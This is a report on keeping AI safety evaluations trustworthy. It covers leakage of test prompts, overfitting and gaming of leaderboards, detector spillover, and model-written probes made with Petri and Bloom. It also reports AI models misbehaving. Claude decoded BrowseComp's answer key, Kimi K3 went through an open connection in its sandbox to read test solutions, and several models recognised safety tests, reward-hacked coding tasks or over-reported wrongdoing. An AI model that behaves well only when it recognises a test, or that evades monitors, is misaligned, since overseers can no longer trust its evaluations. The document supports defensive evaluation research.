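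Training can affect a model's results even on a test that looks different from the training data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures this effect by training models towards one behavioural trait and recording how their other traits change. For models that learned from examples, the best way to predict these changes was to repeat the experiment on other models. The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes, so they accounted for roughly half of the variation. Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern of changes, which had a correlation of only 0.42 with the pattern from examples. A verifier that doesn't know how a rival trained its model would therefore find the side effects hard to predict.

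Spillover can also damage a detector that nobody trained against. In one set of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. They penalised the model whenever one chosen detector rated its work as suspicious, and tracked several others that had no influence on the training. Some of these detectors were language models that read the answers, and others were simple classifiers that looked for signs of deception in the original model's internal activity as it processed the text.

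Training against a weak language model made the classifiers worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against a classifier made the language models worse at it. Training against a strong language model, which rarely missed the cheating, improved most of the other detectors. In one run against a weak detector, the model learned to praise its own code hundreds of times. This fooled the weak detectors and made the strong ones rate honest answers as suspicious too. One strong detector's chance of rating a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

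The researchers used one small model and one type of task, often with few runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain. They also could not have predicted which detectors would get worse. Still, the experiments show that keeping a test secret may not be enough to protect it. A developer who trains against one measure of misconduct could accidentally weaken a verifier's secret test for the same misconduct, without seeing that test or training towards it.

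A verifier should therefore check from time to time that a held-out test still works. It could take models with public weights, train safe and unsafe versions to do well on the well-known public tests, and see whether the held-out test can still distinguish them. The results would apply only partly to a rival's model, especially if the rival used a different training method.

### How the evidence compares with that for skills

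The evidence that developers can overfit a model to a safety test is strong. Chen and colleagues controlled the models' training targets and found that a large improvement on the known test brought little or no improvement on others. Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger commercial model.

There is much less evidence about how often this happens in released models, or how much it raises their published safety scores. For skills, researchers have compared dozens of models on new questions that closely match the old ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* adds direct evidence from models that recite whole test questions with their answers. The nearest equivalent for safety is Young's comparison of safety filters, but its new prompts were too different from the public ones to support a similar conclusion.

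Recitation is also less useful as evidence on a refusal test. A model that writes out a long worked solution must have seen it somewhere, but the correct response to a harmful request is usually a short refusal, which looks much the same whether or not the model has seen the request before. Even if researchers showed that a model remembers the prompt, they would still have to test whether it refuses similar requests.

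A safety version of GSM1k, with new harmful prompts in the style of HarmBench and a matched harmless prompt for each, would help settle the question. With about 300 harmful prompts in each set, researchers could detect a drop of about 5 points from a refusal rate of 90%. To detect training aimed at the type of request, they would also need prompts that differ from HarmBench in format but are no harder to recognise as harmful, and these are much more difficult to produce.

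## How test questions reach the developer

New harmful prompts, such as those needed for a safety version of GSM1k, stay useful only until the developer learns what they are. Leakage occurs when information about secret probes reaches the tested party by any route, and it rarely involves theft. Developers have received test questions because they ran the model, paid for the test or saw its scores. In two recent cases, a model found the answers online by itself.

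### Prompts sent to a developer's servers

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers. Encryption protects a prompt on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the developer can log it. Companies keep logs for ordinary reasons, such as finding faults and catching misuse, so a secret test question could unintentionally end up in a later model's training data.

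Some developers promise to keep no record of a customer's prompts, a policy called zero retention. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that such promises and strict contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential, but that they depend on trust and can fail by accident. The verifier cannot check whether the developer has complied, because it receives only the model's answers, which are the same whether or not the server has kept a copy. An inspector who searched the logs and found nothing would still not know whether a copy existed elsewhere. A research institute that suspects a breach can sue the company, but a foreign government may have no court that both sides accept.

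The verifier can keep its questions from the developer by running the model itself. This is easy with public weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's secret weights to protect a benchmark. They propose running the model and the test together in a secure enclave, a processor area whose encrypted memory even the machine's operator cannot read.

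### Unequal access to prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Users can ask anything, so the test has no fixed list of questions for a developer to learn. However, every question goes to the companies whose models answer it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. One reason is that a company serving its own model sees every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. The Arena also showed some models much more often than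 others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on that model's busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the most-shown model from the start-up Reka.

Old prompts are useful to a developer because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% did so if they counted near-duplicates. To measure what the data is worth, they trained three versions of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on the general knowledge test MMLU:

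| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Similarly, in the experiments with safety benchmarks, training towards one test did little for others.

The Arena's operators dispute how much this experiment proves. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test on which another AI model picks the winner, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much from human voters. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena prompts could be an exception. Several of the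 paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies that received the most data. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can gain from last month's prompts even when next month's are secret, though it does not show that any company trained on Arena prompts.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can also obtain test questions by paying for them. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original research-level mathematics problems. To keep the problems confidential, it had told the mathematicians who wrote them not to send them by email or use common online editors. According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, many of these mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was funding the work.

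The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth thanked the company for its support and appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved over 25% of the problems. In a forum reply, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had barred the group from naming its funder until around that date. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, under a "verbal agreement" not to train on it.

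Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions. Epoch AI was finishing another 50, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Besiroglu had written as though this held-back set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that the group was still developing it.

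In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions under the new arrangement, when a proper test would use problems that nobody at the company had seen. Withholding the solutions gives some protection in mathematics, because a developer would have to pay experts to solve the problems before it could train on them. It would give almost none on a refusal test, because the developer already knows that the right response to a harmful request is to refuse and could train on the questions alone.

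There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and Glazer said he personally believed the o3 score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model scored lower than OpenAI had stated when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score is not evidence of leakage, since a model's score also depends on how much computation it may use for each problem. But a promise not to train on a test leaves the developer free to use it in other ways. Several commenters on the forum post noted that OpenAI could test many experimental models on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score.

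According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which now has 338 problems. The June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of these errors, because few outsiders could check the questions.

### Answers that a model finds online

Some tests let a model use the internet, where it may find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a public benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its makers encrypted the answers so that developers would not collect them by accident with other web text. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified it as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

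In one set of results, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that Claude had reached in unintended ways, possibly including some where it came across a leaked solution. The company blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. Claude still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction because it had a record of what the model did during the test. A verifier that receives only final answers could not have found the problem.

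A similar case followed in August 2026, when the security firm Frontier Security was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. Kimi K3 is an earlier version of the Moonshot model that recited hidden grading rules. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the firm used benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. Kimi K3 found it, downloaded the benchmark's published files and read the solution instead of doing the task.

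Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said this suggested that Kimi lacked the internal guardrails of other models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. One incident is weak support for that comparison, especially as Claude had also used an answer key. Both cases show that encryption or a published rule may not stop a capable model from using answers it can reach. The firm advises blocking network access by default, permitting only the connections a test needs, and checking what the model did as well as its answer, according to The Next Web.

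A model with internet access can copy answers to a test of dangerous capability, but this makes it look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of what a developer hiding a dangerous model would want. Internet access does more damage to a test of conduct. A model that finds its own situation described in a published test can conclude that nothing real is at stake and behave well for that reason. It can also leak a secret probe by typing part of it into a search engine. That gives the text to the company that runs the search engine, which may also develop AI models, as Google does.

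### What repeated scores reveal

A developer can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. The simplest way is to test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that the Arena did not require companies to publish every variant's score.

Choosing the best score among several variants exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that this difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from such random error.

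The likely size of the benefit depends on the number of votes. The scores of the two copies had a standard error of about 11 points. Among 27 equally good variants with errors of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and notes that the gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A fixed secret test lacks this correction, because if the verifier's questions happened to suit the chosen variant, they will suit it again when it retakes the test.

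Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a contestant can go much further by combining scores. They studied Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants receive the test questions and submit lists of answers. The site immediately reports each list's score on one part of the test, but does not say which questions are in that part, and it uses the rest for the final ranking. For questions with two possible answers, the attack has three steps:

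1. The contestant submits many lists of random answers.
2. The contestant keeps every list that scores at least 50%.
3. For each question, the contestant chooses the answer that most of the kept lists give.

In Blum and Hardt's example there are 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 count towards the reported score. A random list gets about 2,000 of these right, give or take 32. The lists that score above average get about 2,025 right, or 50.6%. This is a tiny advantage, but the errors in different lists are unrelated, so a majority vote cancels many of them out. A standard approximation gives these results:

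| Random lists submitted | Lists kept | Majority vote's score on the 4,000 scored questions | On the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 50 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | about 250 | 57.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 61.1% | 50% |

The contestant appears to improve steadily while knowing nothing about the subject. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1.6 percentage points. Smaller tests are easier to attack, because the gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of lists and n is the number of scored questions. With 100 lists, a contestant would therefore score about 63% on a test of 300 questions.

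A verifier would notice if an AI developer submitted random answers to a safety inspection, and a developer is very unlikely to try. But a developer could make many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did this with safety benchmarks whose prompts they had never seen.

The surest defence is to base the final judgement on questions that have never counted towards a reported score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. Kaggle's final ranking works this way. In the example above, the 8,000 unscored questions expose the attack completely.

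### The Ladder mechanism

A verifier who wants to keep scoring contestants on the same questions can report fewer of the scores. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's last published score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and a contestant's first list of answers scores 50.3%, which the Ladder rounds to 50%. If the second list scores 50.8%, the contestant sees 50% again and cannot tell whether it was slightly better or much worse than the first. If the third scores 51.4%, the contestant sees 51%.

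This leaves the majority vote with almost nothing to combine. On 4,000 questions, about one random list in ten scores above 51%, one in 175 above 52%, and one in 13,000 above 53%. Someone who submits 1,000 random lists will therefore usually see only two or three improvements.

For k submissions and n questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

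The number of submissions now matters very little. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the possible error by about 1.3. Under Kaggle's system, the same increase multiplies the error from the majority-vote attack by ten, because that error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. A later version by Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds randomness and reduces the error further on large tests.

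Honest contestants lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, only a few places in the top ten changed. They used a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much two submissions' results vary from question to question. But there had been little overfitting in that competition, so the trial doesn't show that the Ladder corrects overfitting in a real competition.

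The guarantee is much weaker for the small banks of probes that a safety verifier is likely to have. For 300 probes and 100 tests, the formula gives an error of about 25 percentage points, leaving out an unspecified constant factor. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), which is about 12 points here. These are worst-case errors, and most developers would cause smaller ones, but a verifier facing a determined state should not rely on the Ladder to make a small test reusable.

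The verifier would also have to decide who counts as one contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Several companies in one country could share their scores, so it is safer to treat them as a single contestant.

Reporting less hinders an honest developer, who needs to know what went wrong in order to fix it. A verifier could name the type of failure and give a few example probes, then retire them. On dangerous subjects, even this may reveal too much, because an explanation can also show what the verifier knows.

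### Detecting a leak

A verifier can prepare its probes so that a leak is easier to notice. Test makers often put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file that contains the questions. A model is extremely unlikely to guess the sequence, so one that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a copy of one of those files. Markers also help an honest developer filter the files out of its training data.

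A dishonest developer can delete the marker and keep the questions. The marker also doesn't protect probes sent through an API unless the verifier includes it in each prompt, which would let the model recognize the test. A model's failure to complete the marker string is therefore very weak evidence that no leak occurred.

Seeded variants are harder to remove. The verifier writes several versions of each probe that differ only in an unimportant detail, such as the name of an invented company, and sends each developer one version at random. Later it asks a new model to fill in the missing name from the list of versions. With 20 probes and ten versions of each, a model that has never seen them should pick its developer's version for about two probes. Eight or more matches would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. A general preference for certain names cannot explain such a result,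 because the verifier chose the versions at random. If each developer received different versions, the matches also show which copy leaked. This method fails if the developer rewrites the probes before training on them.

Even then, the verifier can detect a leak by comparing a model's results on used probes with its results on a reserve set that no model has yet processed, because this measures the model's behaviour and not its memory of the wording. The verifier writes all the probes together, splits them at random and uses only one half. When it later tests a new model on both halves, a much better result on the used half suggests a leak. GSM1k's makers had to work hard to reduce differences in difficulty between their test and the original, but a random split ensures that neither half is systematically harder. Without a random split, a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for a leak.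 Truong and colleagues cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones. Memorisation is the likely explanation, but the recent problems might also have been harder.

The reserve of held-back questions has to be large, because a small one can establish little. In the original version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI did not have and 11% of those it did, whereas training on the leaked problems should produce the opposite pattern. But if the two sets were equally hard, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance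 about 18% of the time, and the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from access.

Running the comparison also sends the withheld questions to the developer. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro through OpenAI's website and API, so the 20 problems it had withheld from OpenAI reached the company's servers as prompts. A verifier in the same position needs to divide its withheld questions into batches and assume the developer knows each batch after one use.

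## Probes written by programs and by other models

A verifier that uses each question only once needs a steady supply of new ones. People write them slowly and, as happened with GSM1k, discard many drafts. The verifier can instead have a program fill in a template with new details, or have an AI model write the questions.

### Filling in a template

Templates are simplest in mathematics. The test maker replaces the numbers in a problem with variables, and a program draws new values and works out the correct answer each time. Researchers call this a functional version of the problem. It keeps a model from passing with memorised answers, as Schaeffer's team found with MATH, but does little against a model that has practised that type of problem.

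A safety probe usually has no answer to calculate, but the rule that it tests stays the same whatever the details. Suppose the rule is that an AI agent must not switch off security logging, the record of activity on a computer system, in order to finish a job. A template for an agent that maintains a company's servers might have five slots:

| Slot | Options | Example | Effect on the temptation |
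|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 50 | A shipping firm in Rotterdam | None |
| Task | 12 | Move the customer database | Little |
| Deadline | 10 | 6 p.m. on Friday | Little |
| Obstacle | 4 | The logs have filled the disk | Large |
| Oversight | 2 | The supervisor is away until Monday | Large |

The template produces 50 × 12 × 10 × 4 × 2 = 48,000 distinct probes. However, only the last two slots change the temptation much, so the probes test about eight different situations. A model that leaves the logging on at a shipping firm will probably leave it on at a bank too.

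A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this repetition matters:

effective number of probes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of probes, m is the number from each situation, and ρ measures how alike a model's results are within one situation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 probes spread evenly over the eight situations predict the model's behavior in other situations only about as well as 16 independent probes would. Using all 48,000 would still be equivalent to using about 16. A developer can therefore prepare a model for nearly everything the template can produce by training it on the eight situations.

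Published tests often report the number of prompt variants rather than the smaller number of starting prompts. For example, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a program that expanded 808 prompts into about 15,000 by applying eight attack strategies, such as adding text before and after the request. This is a reasonable way to find out which strategies work, but the test still has only 808 starting prompts.

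### Petri

An AI model can vary the situation itself, as well as the names and dates. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A test has three stages:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a description in plain language of a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. A model called the auditor plans the test and plays it out with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, poses as the user, and invents tools and the results they return. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
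3. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery. People can then read the most worrying transcripts.

In one set of tests, the target worked for a fictional organisation and found evidence of wrongdoing in its documents. Some models tried to report the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

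Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional, and outsiders have extra reason for caution because the company's test ranked its own model first.

The second version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), made that kind of bias less likely. It used 181 seed instructions, auditors from two companies and judges from three. Each target had 362 conversations, which produced 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, which were similar.

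Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI tests (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on, Dish, runs the target with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Meridian Labs' release notes list versions up to 3.0.9.

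### Bloom

Petri is designed to find unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. One reason that Anthropic gives for building it is that fixed tests can end up in the training data of new models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how it arises and why it matters.
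2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and any tools.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including resistance to being shut down and agreement with a user's delusions. For each behaviour, they ran three sets of 100 conversations per model. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Designing and generating all four tests took only a few days.

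One test of whether Bloom detects real differences compared models instructed to behave in odd ways, such as flattering the user, with the same models without those instructions. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten behaviors tested. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could be from about 0.7 to 0.9. These figures may also overstate the Claude models' agreement with humans, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting those models' mistakes. Opus and the human scorers agreed most consistently about very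 low and very high scores, which helps when the result depends on a threshold.

Results usually varied little between the three sets of conversations. When the researchers repeated individual scenarios five times, scores were stable for those that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour, but could change between repeats for those in between. Testers can learn a lot from these uncertain cases, as in adaptive exams, so repeating them is better than dropping them.

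The choice of testing model mattered more. A model instructed to grow steadily more enthusiastic scored only about 1 point above the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. In a separate test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging, changing how much the testing model could reason changed much of the ranking, although Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in almost every configuration. A Bloom score therefore means little without a report of the models and settings used to produce it.

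Bloom now runs on top of Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom writes the seed instructions and scoring guide, and Petri runs the test. Bloom comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours. PyPI's *recent updates for petri-bloom* (2026) lists version 0.2.2, from 23 April.

Bloom's users can choose how many of the scenarios are distinct. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 probes consists of ten scenarios and four variations on each. The tester can then report how many scenarios and variations there are, which the total alone doesn't show.

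### Tests for research sabotage at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has combined templates with model-written probes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether a model would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The model worked as a research assistant and could quietly do a poor job.

Each scenario had four slots, which set the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played out the scenario as the auditor. The institute tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

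The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. The judge flagged a small share of conversations, but every one the researchers read from a sample of those was a false alarm. In most of them, the model had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice.

False alarms can easily dominate the results when the behaviour is rare:

reported rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

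Suppose a model sabotages 1% of tasks, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but also flags 3% of honest work. The reported sabotage rate is then 3.9%, and about three in four flags are false. Running more probes would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. The verifier needs people to read the flagged conversations, as the institute did, and a sample of the others to find out what the judge misses.

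The auditor can introduce errors too. The institute had told it to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught the model to solve students' homework instead of helping them learn. Models sometimes refused to help with this version, so their refusals partly reflected the auditor's changes. The researchers then removed the instruction to look for misalignment from some of the tests.

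### Comparable scores or searching tests

An auditor that adapts to each target can follow up signs of weakness. *CART* (2026) presents a tool that uses each result to choose the next probe. The paper reports that, for every model where the comparison was possible, the tool found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did. But two models tested this way get different questions, so a difference in their scores could come from the models or from the auditor.

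Some testers fix every prompt in advance to keep scores comparable. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a safety test for a model developed at the information company Thomson Reuters. They started with 3,867 prompts and added 7,300 variations, including some in disguised spelling or encoded text, to make 11,167 cases. They ran the same cases on five models. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they could not fix those in advance. They accept that a good score therefore does not certify that a model is safe in general.

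The comparison was not fully fair, even though the prompts were identical. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote 2,590 of the original prompts, graded all the answers and was one of the five models tested. When both used extended reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 93.6% and the Thomson model scored 93.4%. Nobody had checked the grades against human judgement, and even slight leniency towards its own answers could have put GLM-5.2 ahead.

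A fixed set of prompts can be fresh for only one round, and only if the verifier keeps it secret and sends it to every model in that round before any developer can train on it. Two states could therefore compare their models on one fixed set, then test each model with an adaptive auditor and report the two results separately. They should report the adaptive result with the auditor used and the number of attempts, because an auditor usually finds more failures the longer it searches.

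### When the developer has the same generator

Petri and Bloom are public, so a developer can run them as often as it likes and train a model on the results. Anthropic's experiment with blackmail scenarios shows the danger. Training on generated near-copies of the scenarios improved the model's results in the known scenarios but not on a broader audit.

The verifier can write its own seed instructions and keep them private. This helps, but a developer that knows which model the verifier uses as auditor can still generate practice material in the same style. Models often repeat themselves. In LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, nearly 80% of the model's attempts at a range of biology tasks opened with the same phrase about exploring the workspace. A generator that repeated itself this much would give its probes a style that another model could learn to recognise.

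The choice of generator also affects which situations the test covers. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions to reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model, although the researchers had requested neither. A generator may overlook some kinds of misconduct altogether, and more probes from the same model would probably not reveal the omission. Using several generators from different developers reduces this risk, unless they all share the same blind spot. People can also add situations that none of the generators suggested.

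If the verifier uses a commercial model as its auditor, information about the test can also leak through the company that runs the model, because that company receives the seed instructions. These describe the test's purpose and often what counts as failure, which is more useful to a developer than the finished probes. The UK institute's auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was made by the company whose models it was testing. Between rival states, it is safer for the verifier to run a model with public weights on its own computers, even if that model is a less skilful auditor. Control of the random seeds that select the probes also matters, especially when two parties have to draw them together.

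### Models that recognise a test

New probes are of limited use if the model can tell it is being tested. A language model can use anything in the conversation as a clue, including an implausible company or a temptation that is too convenient, whereas Volkswagen's cars had to recognise particular conditions.

In the UK institute's tests, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning, so it may have recognised tests without their seeing it. The count also depends on how testers treat rewound conversations. The auditor often rewinds when the target becomes suspicious, so testers who check only the last attempt can miss suspicion in earlier ones.

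Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models also recognise safety tests and change their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 showed signs of recognition in 60% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 17%, but *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk on the findings, notes that its written reasoning also showed that it recognised the scenario as fictional.

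In about 61% of its attempts in LatchBio's study, Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, referred to how its work would be graded or how the test had been made. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28% of attempts, the GPT-5.6 models in 10% to 14%, and Grok 4.5 in none. In a separate set of tasks, K3 did so about as often when the instructions did not mention grading (29%) as when they did (26%).

LatchBio concludes from this that K3 imagines graders that do not exist, but all of these tasks were tests, so K3 may have recognised some of them correctly. Comparing how often K3 thinks about graders in tests and in ordinary use would help to settle the matter. If it does so just as often in real work, its conduct in tests could still be a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. LatchBio also counted phrases in the model's reasoning, which misses cases where K3 recognises a test without saying so. Its percentages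 are not directly comparable with Neo Research's.

A secret test can lose most of its benefit if the model recognises it as a test. In the invented example at the start, an unsafe model passed the secret test 30% of the time, and a pass raised the verifier's confidence in safety from 50% to 76%. If the unsafe model recognises the test 60% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only to 57%. A newly written probe has the same weakness unless it is harder to recognise.

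Testers have made some progress on realism. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision before the target sees them. As a result, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test fell by a median of 47%. The changes also hid some temptations so well that the targets missed them, which can make a model look safer without any change in its character.

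A stricter check is to show a model a test transcript and a real one side by side and ask which is real. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the test half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that the model did so only 4.6% of the time with ordinary Petri tests of whether models cheat on programming tasks. When the auditor had real standing instructions, tool descriptions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests do not seem to have missed much cheating in this case.

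A foreign verifier may not be able to get such material. The UK institute built a realistic setting by intercepting the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sent to the company's servers. It could do this because Claude Code is a public product. To get such material for a rival's internal or military model, the verifier would have to ask the developer for it. The developer could supply misleading material and would learn something about the test from the request.

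A model may still recognise a test by its subject, even if the surroundings are imitated perfectly. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model in the UK study could tell the institute's tests from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, because they put the model in sensitive situations that seldom arise in its normal work. Souly and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, and a verifier cannot safely create that situation just by writing another scenario.

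## A randomised test with published rules and secret draws

A verifier that relies on a private generator has to keep it secret indefinitely. It could instead publish the rules that produce the probes and keep only the draw secret until the developer can no longer change the model. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues worked out mathematically when random draws give a developer reason to train broadly. Cryptographers have found ways for two parties who distrust each other to make a random draw that neither controls.

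### The evaluation game

Truong and colleagues describe a game between a verifier and a developer. It has a finite set of tasks, F. A task can be anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to the average over a whole benchmark. Each task has a weight, μ, for how much it matters to society, such as how often people meet it in real use. Neither player necessarily knows every task, and the developer may know some that the verifier does not, because it has private tests of its own. The game has three steps:

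1. The verifier publishes its scoring rule and its method of choosing tasks, which may include a random draw.
2. The developer reads both and chooses a model.
3. The draw takes place and the verifier publishes the score.

The developer's payoff is the published score, while the verifier's is the model's importance-weighted average score over all of F, which the verifier cannot measure directly.

In this game, training always makes a model better at the tasks it trains on. The developer cannot memorise answers or build a model that behaves well only when tested, so it can game the test only by neglecting tasks that will not count.

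Suppose ten kinds of harm matter equally and the verifier can test for six of them. An untrained model scores 40% on each kind. The developer can train on the six and reach 90% on those, or spread the same effort over all ten and reach 80% on each:

| Training | Average on the verifier's six kinds | Average on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 70% |
| Broad | 80% | 80% |

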